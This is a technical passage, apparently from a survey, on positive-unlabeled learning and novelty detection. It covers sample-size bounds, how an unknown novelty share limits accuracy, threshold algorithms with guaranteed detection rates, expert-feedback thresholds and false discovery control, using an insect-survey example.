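The remedy is to put the labeled cases back into the unlabeled sample when computing the unlabeled term of the risk. The 300 labeled and 700 unlabeled insects together are again a fair sample from PX. Wang and colleagues tested this on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They divided the CIFAR-10 categories into two classes in two different ways. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the remedy.

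| Method | CIFAR-10, first division | CIFAR-10, second division | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator | 80.2 → 85.9 | 66.2 → 77.2 | 71.1 → 75.0 |
| Non-negative estimator | 82.0 → 85.5 | 74.3 → 77.7 | 75.6 → 76.5 |
| Variational method (VPU) | 84.9 → 86.4 | 77.0 → 77.7 | 56.4 → 77.5 |
| Dist-PU, a method from 2022 | 81.6 → 87.1 | 73.5 → 72.6 | 70.4 → 72.0 |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Without the remedy, labeling more cases made the classifiers worse, because a higher c moves the nominal share of the unlabeled sample further from θ.

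A detector with a fixed false positive limit is less affected by this problem. Labeling at random changes only the proportions of the unlabeled sample, so an ideal classifier still ranks the cases correctly. In practice, the ranking can also get worse. On the first division of CIFAR-10, the remedy raised the AUROC of the unbiased estimator from 88.7% to 92.7%, though it barely changed that of the non-negative estimator (from 92.6% to 92.2%).

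Wang and colleagues found a second flaw in published comparisons. Many researchers choose settings such as the learning rate by checking accuracy on validation data with labels from both classes, which a real PU learner does not have. A learner that knows θ can instead use the error formula to rank classifiers by accuracy, since it needs only RX and R0 on held-back clean and unlabeled cases. On the first division of CIFAR-10, a method called Holistic-PU reached 81.8% accuracy when the researchers chose its settings with full labels, but only 50.2%, no better than chance, when they used the error formula. No method was best on every dataset, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

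### How much data the learner needs if a perfect rule exists

Several results on sample size concern learners that minimize RX + γR0 for some number γ. Substituting the formula for RX gives

RX + γR0 = θ + πR1 + (γ−θ)R0.

The learner thus weighs missed novelties by their true share, π, and false positives by γ−θ. Three choices of γ cover most of the theory:

| γ | What the learner minimizes | Does it need θ? |
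|---|---|---|
| 2θ | Total errors | Yes |
| 1 | Balanced error | No |
| Very large | Missed novelties, among rules with no false positives | No |

The method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2002 corresponds to a very large γ. Among the rules that flag no clean cases, the learner picks the one that flags the most unlabeled cases. This works when some rule in the set classifies every case correctly (the realizable case). The learner does not need to know θ, because the term 2θR0 in the error formula is zero for the perfect rule.

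For a set of rules with VC dimension V, it is enough for each sample to have on the order of

(V log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

cases, as Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, show again with a shorter proof. The proof has two steps:

1. With this many clean cases, any rule that wrongly flags more than a fraction ε of nominal cases will almost certainly flag at least one case in the clean sample. The learner rejects such rules, so the chosen rule has a false positive rate of at most ε.
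2. The chosen rule leaves no more unlabeled cases unflagged than the perfect rule does. For every novelty in the unlabeled sample that it misses, it must therefore wrongly flag at least one nominal case. Since it flags few nominal cases, it also misses few novelties.

Mansouri and Ben-David also prove that no method can manage with substantially fewer clean cases for all distributions.

Whether the learner needs unlabeled cases depends on the set of rules it can choose from. If the known species have wing lengths within some interval, the shortest interval that contains all the clean cases is a good rule and requires no unlabeled data. If a straight line separates nominal cases from novelties in a plane, the learner cannot tell from clean cases alone on which side of them the line lies. In general, a learner can do without unlabeled data only if the intersections of the regions that the rules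 leave unflagged form a set with a finite VC dimension. Intersections of half-planes include polygons with any number of sides, so their VC dimension is infinite.

Realizability is a strong assumption for novelty detection because it implies that nominal cases and novelties never overlap. In the running example, nominal insects occur in all three cells, so with enough clean cases the rule of Liu and colleagues flags nothing. If half the unlabeled insects were novel, the rule would misclassify 50% of the unlabeled insects, while flagging cells b and c would misclassify only 20%.

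Liu and colleagues therefore also cover the case where the classes overlap. The user chooses the fraction of the labeled class that the rule must recognize, and the learner minimizes the number of unlabeled cases it assigns to that class. When the nominal class is the labeled one, choosing this fraction sets α, the limit on the false positive rate.

*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) studies a learner that can ask an expert about particular unlabeled cases. The expert can confirm only nominal cases, and recognizes each one with probability ω. If the expert does not confirm a case, it may be novel, or the expert may have failed to recognize it as nominal.

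If the learner knows θ, it can consider only rules that leave at most about a fraction θ of the unlabeled cases unflagged. For any such rule, missed novelties can outnumber false alarms only slightly, so answers about nominal cases are enough to control both errors. The learner asks only about cases on which the remaining rules disagree. In the realizable case with continuous features, the number of questions grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, and in proportion to 1/ω. It also depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining rules become more alike. If θ is unknown, the learner can narrow it down as it learns, using a kind of binary search.

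### When no rule is perfect

If no rule in the set is free of errors, a learner that knows θ can minimize RX + 2θR0. To come within ε of the lowest error rate of any rule in the set, it needs on the order of V/ε² cases in each sample, ignoring logarithmic factors. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that this is close to the best possible, even if the learner knows that θ is one half. For V = 11 and ε = 0.02, V/ε² is 27,500 and V/ε is 550, both before constants are included.

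A learner that does not know θ faces a more serious problem, which more data cannot solve. Suppose that a camera records every insect identically. The clean sample then consists of m identical images and the unlabeled sample of n identical images, whatever θ is. The learner can only flag everything or nothing:

| Decision | Error if θ = 0.75 | Error if θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
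| Flag everything | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For each value of θ, the best decision has an error of 0.25, but the learner cannot tell from the data which decision that is. Whichever decision it picks, its error is three times the best possible for one of the two values. Choosing by coin toss gives an average error of 0.5, which is still twice the best.

In general the factor is

max(θ, 1−θ) / min(θ, 1−θ),

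which is 0.75/0.25 = 3 for θ = 0.75. The argument applies to any set with at least two different rules, because one can choose a case on which two rules disagree and let it be the only case that ever occurs. Knowing the lowest achievable error would not help either, because it is 0.25 for both values of θ.

Mansouri and Ben-David also show that a learner can always come close to this factor by minimizing RX + R0, which is the balanced-error rule with γ = 1. The chosen rule has the lowest sum R0 + R1 of any rule in the set. Any rule's total error is between min(θ, 1−θ) and max(θ, 1−θ) times this sum. The chosen rule's error is therefore at most max(θ, 1−θ)/min(θ, 1−θ) times the lowest error in the set, apart from sampling error.

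The factor describes the worst case. In the running example, the balanced-error rule flags b and c and misclassifies 30% of insects, only 1.2 times the minimum of 25%. For rare novelties, the guarantee is almost useless. With π = 0.01 the factor is 99, and the minimum error is at most 1% because flagging nothing achieves that, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 99%.

A rough estimate of θ helps a great deal. If the learner estimates θ as θ̂ and uses γ = 2θ̂, it weights false positives by 2θ̂−θ instead of θ. The factor is then the larger of (2θ̂−θ)/θ and its inverse. For a true θ of 0.75, estimates of 0.70 and 0.80 give factors of 1.15 and 1.13.

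### How irreducibility removes the obstacle

Irreducibility means that P1 contains no portion of P0. This rules out the example with identical images, where nominal cases and novelties have the same distribution. If P1 is irreducible, the largest possible nominal share equals θ, so a learner can estimate θ from the two samples and then minimize total errors.

Irreducibility removes the obstacle only as the sample size grows to infinity. If the classes differ only in a very rare pattern that some nominal insects show, P1 is irreducible. But the samples will probably not contain the pattern, so the learner has to make the same blind choice as before. Because the pattern can be arbitrarily rare, no fixed sample size removes the factor of 3 for every irreducible distribution.

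The rule of Liu and colleagues avoids the obstacle in another way. In the realizable case, some rule perfectly separates novelties from nominal cases, so P1 is irreducible, and the learner never has to estimate θ.

### Biased clean samples

People often label the cases that are easiest to obtain or recognize, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out. In the insect survey, a museum might own many specimens of large, showy insects and few small brown ones.

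Suppose that collectors pick up nominal insects from cell b at half the rate of the other cells. The clean sample then has proportions of about 0.71, 0.18 and 0.12 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A batch with no novelties has a smaller share of its insects in cell a than this sample does, so with enough data the estimated novelty share is 15%.

Weighting each labeled case by one over its propensity score corrects the bias by restoring the proportions of P0. The propensity score is the probability that a nominal case with given features receives a label, and it is rarely available. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that most methods must either estimate the scores or make restrictive assumptions about how people choose cases to label, and proposes a less restrictive assumption.

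Bias does much less harm in the realizable case. Let r be the lowest ratio of a region's probability in the biased sample to its probability under P0, counting only regions on which two rules disagree. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the rule of Liu and colleagues still works, but that the number of clean cases it needs rises from about V/ε to about V/(rε). The number of unlabeled cases it needs stays the same.

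For example, if collectors pick up some kinds of insect at a tenth of their natural rate, ten times as many clean cases are enough. The learner doesn't need to know r or θ. It uses the clean cases only to reject any rule that flags one of them, so they have to include every kind of nominal case but need not match the natural proportions.

The problem becomes much harder if the clean sample also contains kinds of case that never occur in the survey, such as museum specimens from another continent. The learner may then wrongly reject a rule that is perfect for the survey because the rule flags some of these specimens. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the total number of cases needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for a set of rules with VC dimension 1.

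Their remedy assumes a margin, a distance below which any two cases belong to the same class. The learner divides the feature space into small boxes, discards clean cases from boxes that contain no unlabeled ones, and applies the rule of Liu and colleagues to the remaining cases. With ten features scaled from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.1, there are about 10¹⁵ boxes, and the guarantee requires at least that many unlabeled cases.

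When the classes overlap, more data does not remove the error caused by bias. For a learner that knows θ, the general bound of Mansouri and Ben-David adds 8θ times the largest gap between the biased sample's distribution and P0, measured over regions where two rules disagree, assuming the set of rules includes the one that flags nothing. With θ = 0.75, a gap of 10 percentage points adds 0.6 to the bound, more than twice the 0.25 error of flagging nothing.

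### Unlabeled cases from the wrong population

The unlabeled sample can also be imperfect. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, give the example of a search for genes that cause disease. The confirmed genes come from specialized studies, but the unlabeled ones may come from a list of all known genes, many of which are irrelevant.

They assume that the clean sample is fair and that a perfect rule exists, but let the unlabeled cases come from a reference distribution Q instead of PX. Q has to cover PX in the sense that, for every region S,

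PX(S) ≤ Q(S)^(1/q) / σ,

where σ is a known constant between 0 and 1, and q is a known constant of at least 1. Any region that matters under PX must therefore have a reasonable probability under Q, but Q may also contain any amount of irrelevant material that fits within this limit. If half of the reference sample comes from PX and half from somewhere else, the condition holds with σ = 0.5 and q = 1.

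Ordinary empirical risk minimization, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the sample while treating unlabeled cases as novelties, can fail under this condition. So can a single application of the rule of Liu and colleagues. An example from the paper shows why. Suppose that each case is a number, and that a rule must leave everything on one side of some threshold unflagged. Clean cases are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and reference cases between −2 and 2. Two situations fit these data:

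- PX covers −2 to 1, and the novelties lie below −1. The rule "flag everything below −1" is perfect.
- PX covers −1 to 2, and the novelties lie above 1. The rule "flag everything above 1" is perfect.

In each situation, the other rule misses every novelty and misclassifies a third of all cases. The learner cannot tell the situations apart, so any method that returns a single rule of this kind fails in at least one of them. The combined rule "flag everything below −1 or above 1" makes no errors in either situation, but it is not in the original set.

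Lee and colleagues build such combinations step by step. The learner finds the rule that flags as many reference cases as possible while flagging almost no clean cases. It then discards the flagged reference cases and repeats the search on the rest. At the end, it flags every case that any of the rules flags. In the example, the first round might remove everything below −1 and the second everything above 1.

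The process ends because each round must make progress. Suppose the rules so far still miss novelties making up a fraction ε of PX. By the covering condition, these novelties lie in a region with probability at least (σε)^q under Q. The perfect rule would flag that region without flagging any nominal cases, so the rule the learner picks must remove at least as much of Q, apart from sampling error. After about 1/(σε)^q rounds, nothing is left to remove.

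The method needs on the order of V/(εσ)^(2q) cases in each sample, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For V = 11, ε = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, this is 110,000 cases if q = 1 and about a billion if q = 2. If Q also contains little that is absent from PX, meaning that PX(S) ≥ σQ(S) for every region S, the number for q = 1 falls to about V/(εσ²), or 2,200 with the same values.

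## Can a detector be guaranteed to catch a chosen fraction of novelties?

A detector can be guaranteed to catch a chosen fraction of novelties if the user knows an upper bound on the novelty share π and has enough data. The user cannot get that bound from the two samples, so it has to come from outside knowledge or from an expert who labels some of the cases.

Users commonly set the threshold from nominal cases alone, which controls false positives but not the detection rate. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, cite results from OpenOOD, a benchmark for image detectors. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of nominal images, the detectors missed between 60% and 96% of the novel ones. (Their "false positive rate" is the fraction of novelties missed, because they treat nominal cases as the positive class.)

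In 2018, Liu and colleagues proposed an algorithm for open category detection that lets the user choose the detection rate instead. They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who wrote about text classification in 2002.

### From two score distributions to a threshold

The algorithm can use any anomaly detector that gives each case a score, with higher scores for cases that look more novel. Let G0(t), GX(t) and G1(t) be the fractions of nominal cases, unlabeled cases and novelties that score at most t. If the detector flags every score above t, then G1(t) is the fraction of novelties it misses. The unlabeled scores are a mixture too, so GX = (1−π)G0 + πG1, and therefore

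G1(t) = (GX(t) − (1−π)G0(t)) / π.

If π is known, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Score every case in both samples.
2. For each observed score t, compute the fractions of clean and unlabeled cases that score at most t.
3. Put these fractions into the formula to estimate G1(t).
4. Choose the highest t for which the estimate is at most q, where q is the target for the fraction missed.

The highest such threshold gives the fewest false alarms. Suppose that π = 0.1 and each sample has 1,000 insects. If 900 clean insects and 815 unlabeled ones score at most t, the estimated fraction of novelties missed is (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 5%. If ten more unlabeled insects scored at most t, the estimate would rise to 15%, because the formula divides the change of 0.01 by π.

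With noisy fractions, the estimate of G1 can be negative or fall as t rises, which a real cumulative distribution cannot do. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the estimate with the closest valid distribution, but the replacement did not help. In one test with π = 0.1 and 10,000 cases per sample, it raised the average detection rate from 95.1% to 96.4% and the average false positive rate from 3% to 19%.

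### How much data the guarantee takes

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper gives a PAC guarantee. If both samples have n cases and

n > ½ · ln(2/(1−√(1−δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2−π)/π)²,

then with probability at least 1−δ the detector catches at least a fraction 1−q−ε of novelties. For ε = δ = 0.05, the required sizes are:

| Novelty share π | Cases needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,900 |
| 0.25 | 42,800 |
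| 0.1 | 315,000 |
| 0.01 | 34.6 million |

With q = 0.05, these sizes guarantee a detection rate of 90%, with 95% confidence.

The proof uses an inequality that Pascal Massart published in 1990. For n independent scores, the largest gap between the observed and true cumulative distributions exceeds λ/√n with probability at most 2e^(−2λ²). The argument then has three steps:

1. The error in the estimate of G1 is at most 1/π times the error in GX plus (1−π)/π times the error in G0.
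2. If both errors are at most πε/(2−π), the total is at most ε. The stated n makes each of them exceed this limit with probability at most 1−√(1−δ). The samples are independent, so both stay within it with probability at least 1−δ.
3. The limit holds for all thresholds at once, so it also holds for the one the algorithm picks after seeing the data. The estimate there is at most q, so the true fraction missed is at most q + ε.

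One can also solve the formula for ε at a given sample size. With π = 0.1 and 10,000 cases per sample, ε is 0.28, so the theorem cannot guarantee a detection rate above 72%.

The proof assumes that the scoring rule is fixed before the two samples are drawn. Liu and colleagues, in their experiments, trained the detector on the clean sample and scored each clean case using only the parts of the model that had not been trained on it. This procedure saves data, but the theorem does not strictly cover it.

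The 2022 journal version by Liu and colleagues shows how to divide a fixed number of cases between the two samples. If the allowance δ is shared equally, the best ratio of unlabeled to clean cases is (1−π)^(−2/3). The unlabeled sample should then contain 52% of the cases when π = 0.1 and 82% when π = 0.9, so an even split is nearly optimal when novelties are rare.

A better way to reduce the amount of data needed is to collect the unlabeled sample where novelties are common. The threshold remains valid for later batches with a different π, as long as their novelties come from the same P1. If an ecologist could raise π from 0.01 to 0.1 by sampling at sites where unknown species are more common, without changing the mix of those species, the required sample size would fall by a factor of about 110.

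### What a poor scoring rule costs

The formula for G1 holds for any score, so the guarantee holds even for a poor detector, although a poor detector raises more false alarms. If the scores are pure noise, for example, all three distributions are the same. The threshold that misses 5% of novelties then leaves only 5% of nominal cases unflagged, so the false positive rate is 95%.

The 2022 paper shows that, with a slightly larger sample, the user can also bound the false positive rate. The bound is the observed rate plus a margin of √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.015 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. This margin does not depend on π because the user measures false positives directly on the clean sample.

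### Results when the share is known

Both papers tested the algorithm with an isolation forest, a detector that gives high scores to cases that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The synthetic data had nine features, each following N(0, 1) for nominal cases. For each novelty, three or four randomly chosen features followed N(3, 1) instead. The target detection rate was 95%, and the algorithm used the true π. The table shows the average detection rate and false positive rate over 100 repetitions.

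| π | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.0% / 3.3% | 88.4% / 3.0% | 91.8% / 5.4% |
| 0.05 | 82.6% / 8.2% | 92.3% / 2.2% | 94.5% / 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% / 10.1% | 93.4% / 1.7% | 95.1% / 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 92.9% / 12.6% | 94.9% / 1.8% | 94.9% / 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 95.2% / 8.4% | 95.1% / 1.3% | 95.0% / 1.4% |

With the ideal threshold, the false positive rate would have been about 5% for n = 100 and between 1% and 1.5% for the larger samples. The top left entry is low because 100 unlabeled cases with π = 0.01 contain about one novelty.

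The averages don't show how much the results varied between repetitions. For π = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the average false positive rate was 5.4% but the median was 0.6%. In most repetitions the threshold was too high, so the detector missed more novelties than intended. In a few it was so low that the detector flagged a large share of nominal cases.

The theorem requires far more data than the algorithm needed here. For each setting, Liu and colleagues found the detection rate that 95 of the 100 repetitions reached, then computed the sample size the theorem would need to guarantee it. With the 95% target, the computed size was about 40 to 3,000 times the actual size, and the gap was widest for π = 0.01. This is partly because Massart's inequality allows for the error in the middle of a distribution, where it is largest. When novelties are rare and the detector is good, nearly all cases score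 below the threshold, and the sampling error there is much smaller.

On real data, the false positive rate varied greatly. The next table, from the 2022 paper, again uses a target of 95% and π = 0.1. For the last two columns, the algorithm was given π = 0.108 instead of the true value.

| Dataset | n | Detection rate | False positive rate | Detection rate, using 0.108 | False positive rate, using 0.108 |
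|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 17.4% |
| Page blocks | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% | 93.9% | 25.4% |
| Optical digits | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 94.2% | 29.6% |
| Letter recognition | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 92.8% | 30.5% |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Landsat | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% | 92.6% | 42.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% | 93.2% | 67.8% |
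| Covertype | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% | 93.2% | 81.6% |

The isolation forest scored every dataset except Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, where the scores came from a neural network trained on 200 nominal classes. The other 800 classes were the novelties. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, the scores were hardly better than noise, but the detection rate was still close to the target. With π = 0.4, detection rates were between 94.2% and 95.1% on all eight datasets, but false positive rates were about as high as before or higher.

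A better detector can make a large difference. The 2018 paper also reports results for LODA, a detector that combines many one-dimensional histograms, on a set of satellite measurements called Landsat. With 1,532 cases per sample and π = 0.1, LODA caught 92.4% of novelties at a false positive rate of 12.7%.

### Using an upper bound instead of the exact share

The guarantee also holds if the user enters an upper bound π′ in place of π, provided that the detector is *admissible*. This means that G0(t) ≥ GX(t) for every t, or equivalently that novelties tend to score at least as high as nominal cases at every threshold. Let G1′ be the result of the formula with π′. Then

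G1′(t) − G1(t) = (1/π − 1/π′) · (G0(t) − GX(t)).

Neither factor is negative, so G1′ is never below G1, the true fraction missed. A threshold that is safe for G1′ is therefore safe for G1. The required sample size is that for π′, which is smaller than the sample size for π.

Unlike irreducibility, admissibility can be checked up to sampling error, because it is a condition on two distributions that the learner can observe. It failed for the inductive method on the ionosphere and splice datasets in the 2010 experiments. An ideal classifier trained to separate clean from unlabeled cases always gives an admissible score, because its score rises with the likelihood ratio p1/p0.

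The price of a loose bound is a higher false positive rate. Using π′ means treating a share π′−π of nominal cases as novelties that the detector also has to catch. Even a perfect scoring rule suffers from this. If every novelty scores above every nominal case, then G1′ = (1 − π/π′)G0 for thresholds below the novelties. False positives are avoidable only if 1 − π/π′ is at most q. Otherwise, with unlimited data, the false positive rate is

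1 − q/(1 − π/π′).

With q = 0.05, overestimating π by up to about 5% does not raise the false positive rate. When π = 0.1, a bound of 0.108 gives a false positive rate of 32.5%, and a bound of 0.2 gives 90%. The Shuttle results, where the scores separate the classes almost perfectly, follow this pattern. The false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 3.6% with a bound of 0.104 and to 17.4% with 0.108. When π was 0.4, the rate stayed at 0.1% with a bound of 0.408, which is only 2% too high.

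Across the six tabular datasets in the 2022 paper, overestimating π by at most 0.01 raised the detection rate by 0.1 to 4.7 percentage points and the false positive rate by up to 24.6 points. In the 2018 paper, the largest increase in the false positive rate was 33.6 points. To get a high detection rate with few false positives, the user therefore needs to know π quite precisely, not just a safe upper limit.

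### The samples give a bound on the wrong side

The guarantee needs an upper bound on π, but the data provide only lower bounds. In 2018, Liu and colleagues thought an estimator guaranteed to exceed π could be found. In 2022, they cited Blanchard and colleagues' proof that no informative upper bound holds for all distributions, and concluded that an expert would have to supply the bound.

Estimators of the maximal nominal share do not solve the problem, because they estimate the minimal novelty share, π*, which is below π whenever P1 contains a portion of P0. If the user enters a value below π, the algorithm underestimates the fraction of novelties that an admissible detector misses.

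In the running example, suppose the true share π is 0.3125, but a learner who assumes irreducibility uses π* = 0.25. To miss at most 5% of novelties, the learner flags all of cell b and a random three quarters of cell c, at a false positive rate of 37.5%. The learner calculates a detection rate of 95%, but the true rate is 83.5%. The learner cannot find this error from the data, because the data would have the same distribution if π were 0.25 and the calculation were correct.

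A bound of 0.3125 would be safe in both cases, but the learner would then flag b, c and about 58% of cell a, which would raise the false positive rate to 75%. If π were 0.25, half of those false alarms would be unnecessary.

The 2022 paper nevertheless tests the effect of estimating π. It compares nine estimators on synthetic data, including the kernel methods KM1 and KM2 and several methods based on classifier scores. One new estimator tries values of π from 0.005 upward and computes the novelty score distribution that the formula implies for each value. It then measures how far that distribution is from a valid one and simulates how large this distance would be from sampling noise alone. The estimate is the smallest value of π whose distance lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the simulated distances, a range that Liu and colleagues describe as a heuristic choice.

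The new method and the kernel methods tended to overestimate π, while two methods based on ROC curves tended to underestimate it. Most estimates approached the true value as the samples grew. Further experiments combined five of the estimators with the threshold algorithm on the six tabular datasets. With larger samples, detection rates came close to the target, and false positive rates came close to those obtained with the true π. One method consistently overestimated π, which led to many false positives. The new method seriously underestimated π on Covertype when it used isolation forest scores.

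Liu and colleagues recommend computing three of the estimates, then using the new method if the three agree and one of the ROC-based methods if they don't. That fallback is questionable for a user who cares most about missed novelties, because it tends to err toward missing too many. The synthetic data approximately satisfied the separability assumption by construction, so those tests do not show how the estimators behave when the assumption fails.

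### Where an upper bound can come from

Liu and colleagues suggest getting an upper bound on the fraction of novelties from knowledge of the field, earlier data, or inspection of part of the unlabeled sample. An ecologist may know from past surveys that unknown species rarely exceed 10% of a catch. A correct bound is enough for the guarantee, but setting it cautiously high leads to many false alarms.

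Inspection requires an expert who can recognize novelties, but no assumption about P1. If an expert examines k randomly chosen unlabeled cases and finds no novelty, then with 95% confidence π is below any u for which (1−u)^k is at most 0.05. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to limit false alarms across product categories in factory inspection. Certifying a rate of 20%, 10% or 5% takes at least 14, 29 or 59 independent draws with no failures. An ecologist who finds no unknown species among 59 random insects can therefore use 5% as the upper bound on π.

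The bound is less useful when the expert does find novelties. Finding 20 among 200 random cases gives an upper limit of about 14% on their share. If the true share is 10%, using this limit would raise the false positive rate above 80%, even with a perfect scoring rule and q = 0.05.

The 20 labeled novelties are more useful as a direct sample from P1. Suppose the user sets the threshold at the lowest score among k labeled novelties. If the scores are continuous and the scoring rule was fixed beforehand, the chance that this threshold misses more than a fraction η of all novelties is (1−η)^k. With 95% confidence, the user can guarantee a detection rate of at least 86% using 20 labeled novelties, or 90% using 29.

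At π = 0.1, finding 29 novelties takes about 290 labels, whereas Theorem 1 requires 315,000 cases in each sample and a bound on π for the same guarantee. The threshold algorithm is therefore mainly useful when nobody can label cases reliably, or when labels are very expensive and good knowledge of π is already available.

Labels can also narrow the range of π indirectly. In the active learning method of Mansouri and colleagues, the learner keeps a set of rules compatible with the expert's answers so far. If one of these rules is perfect, every case that none of them flags must be nominal. If such cases make up a fraction b of the batch, the novelty share in the batch is at most 1−b. This upper bound requires the strong assumption that a perfect rule exists.

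### Learning the threshold from an expert's checks

In many applications an expert examines every alarm anyway. Vishwakarma and colleagues use the resulting labels to set the threshold while the detector is running, which makes a bound on π unnecessary. Cases arrive one at a time from a mixture with an unknown share of novelties, and the system does the following:

1. At first, it flags everything, so no novelty is missed.
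2. The expert labels every flagged case. The system also sends each unflagged case to the expert with a small probability p.
3. A novelty found by one of these random checks counts 1/p times, because it stands for others that nobody checked.
4. The system estimates the fraction of novelties missed at each possible threshold and adds an allowance for sampling error. It then moves to the highest threshold at which the total is within the user's limit.

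For example, suppose the expert has found 90 novelties among flagged cases and one in the random checks. With p = 0.1, the one from the random checks counts as ten, so the estimated fraction missed is 10/(90 + 10) = 10%. *ASAT*, a follow-up by Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), uses this form of estimate.

The allowance has to cover all thresholds and all times at once, and account for earlier thresholds determining which cases receive labels. Under the theorem's assumptions, with high probability, the fraction missed stays within the limit once the system has seen a minimum number of novelties. The guarantee requires neither irreducibility nor a clean sample.

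The guarantee requires a long initial period in which the expert examines every case. For a 5% limit on misses, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 possible thresholds, the printed formula requires about 18,000 novelties before the system can leave any case unflagged. At π = 0.1, that means about 180,000 cases. Massart's inequality, which covers all thresholds but only one moment in time, would require about 740 novelties. The printed formula requires more because its guarantee must hold at all times and its constants are loose.

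Yamada and colleagues also retrain the scoring rule as the expert finds more novelties, which reduces false alarms. Their guarantee covers a version that sets the threshold using only labels collected after the latest retraining, because the new scoring rule was trained on the earlier ones. Each retraining therefore requires a new set of labeled novelties. If the kinds of novelty change over time, the system can exceed its limit on misses until it adapts.

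### When the cases change

These guarantees assume that future novelties come from the same distribution as those in the data. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable for insect surveys, but not when adversaries can choose novelties that the detector misses.

The threshold algorithm also assumes that nominal cases have the same score distribution in both samples, and when π is small, even a slight difference can cause a large error. Suppose π = 0.1 and slight blur in the field images raises the scores of known insects, reducing the share of them below the threshold by one percentage point. The formula then underestimates the fraction of novelties missed by 0.9 × 0.01/0.1, or nine percentage points. A detector with a calculated detection rate of 95% would catch only 86%.

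Unlabeled data cannot reveal this error. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a theorem that drift in the nominal cases and contamination by novelties are indistinguishable without labels. Its threshold method limits only false positives, and that guarantee depends on an assumption about drift that nobody can verify from unlabeled data. The expert's checks avoid this problem because the estimate of missed novelties uses only the scores of labeled novelties.

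## Can the fraction of false alarms among flagged cases be controlled?

Yes, a user can keep the fraction of false alarms below a chosen level on average over repeated use. This requires no knowledge of π or P1, but nominal cases must follow the same distribution in both samples. The guarantee does not cover how many novelties the detector finds, and a detector that flags nothing satisfies it.

### False discoveries and false positives

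The false discovery proportion is the fraction of a batch's flagged cases that are false alarms, or zero if the detector flags nothing. Its average over repeated batches is the false discovery rate (FDR). The false positive rate, by contrast, is the fraction of nominal cases that the detector flags. A taxonomist who has to examine every flagged case may care more about the FDR, because it determines how much of that work is wasted.

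The fraction of false alarms among flagged cases can be very different from the false positive rate. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%. In a batch of 1,000 insects with π = 0.25, it raises about 225 correct alarms and 38 false ones, so 14% of its alarms are false. With π = 0.01, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so 85% are false.

For a fixed rule, the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms is called the marginal FDR. It equals (1−π)R0/(1−RX), where R0 is the false positive rate and 1−RX is the flagged share of the mixture. In the running example, where π = 0.25:

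| Cells flagged | False positive rate | Share of mixture flagged | Flagged cases that are nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.10 | 0.125 | 60% |
| b | 0.30 | 0.425 | 53% |
| b and c | 0.40 | 0.55 | 55% |
| a, b and c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |

If a rule flags any insects, at least 53% of them are expected to be false alarms, because an insect in cell b has a 53% chance of being nominal and the chance is higher in the other cells. With a target of 10%, the only safe choice is to flag nothing. In general, the lowest achievable fraction of false alarms is 1−π divided by the highest value of pX/p0. Irreducibility does not help, because it concerns the lowest value of that ratio. Blanchard and colleagues note that the lowest achievable fraction is usually above zero, and that a procedure should report failure if the user's target is below it.

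### Multiple testing as a special case

The FDR comes from multiple testing, where a scientist tests many hypotheses at once, such as whether each of 40,000 genes is equally active under two conditions. Each test gives a p-value, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if there is no effect. In the "random effects" model, each hypothesis independently has a real effect with probability π, and the p-values of real effects follow a distribution P1. The p-values therefore come from the mixture (1−π) · Uniform + π · P1.

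Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is the contamination model with three restrictions. Each case is a p-value, a single number between 0 and 1, the learner knows that P0 is uniform, and the detector must flag every p-value up to some threshold. The last restriction doesn't rule out the best detector only if real effects become steadily rarer as the p-value rises. Otherwise the best rule may flag several separate intervals.

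The identifiability problem is also the same. In *A stochastic process approach to false discovery control*, Genovese and Wasserman (2004) call P1 "pure" if it contains no uniform component. The nominal distribution is uniform here, so purity is the same condition as irreducibility.

Purity can depend on how the scientist computes the p-value. Suppose the test statistic follows N(0, 1) without an effect and N(2, 1) with one. One-sided p-values are pure, because the density ratio approaches zero for very negative statistics. Two-sided p-values merge positive and negative statistics of the same size. The ratio then has a minimum of e^(−2) ≈ 0.14, so P1 is a mixture with 14% of its weight on the uniform distribution.

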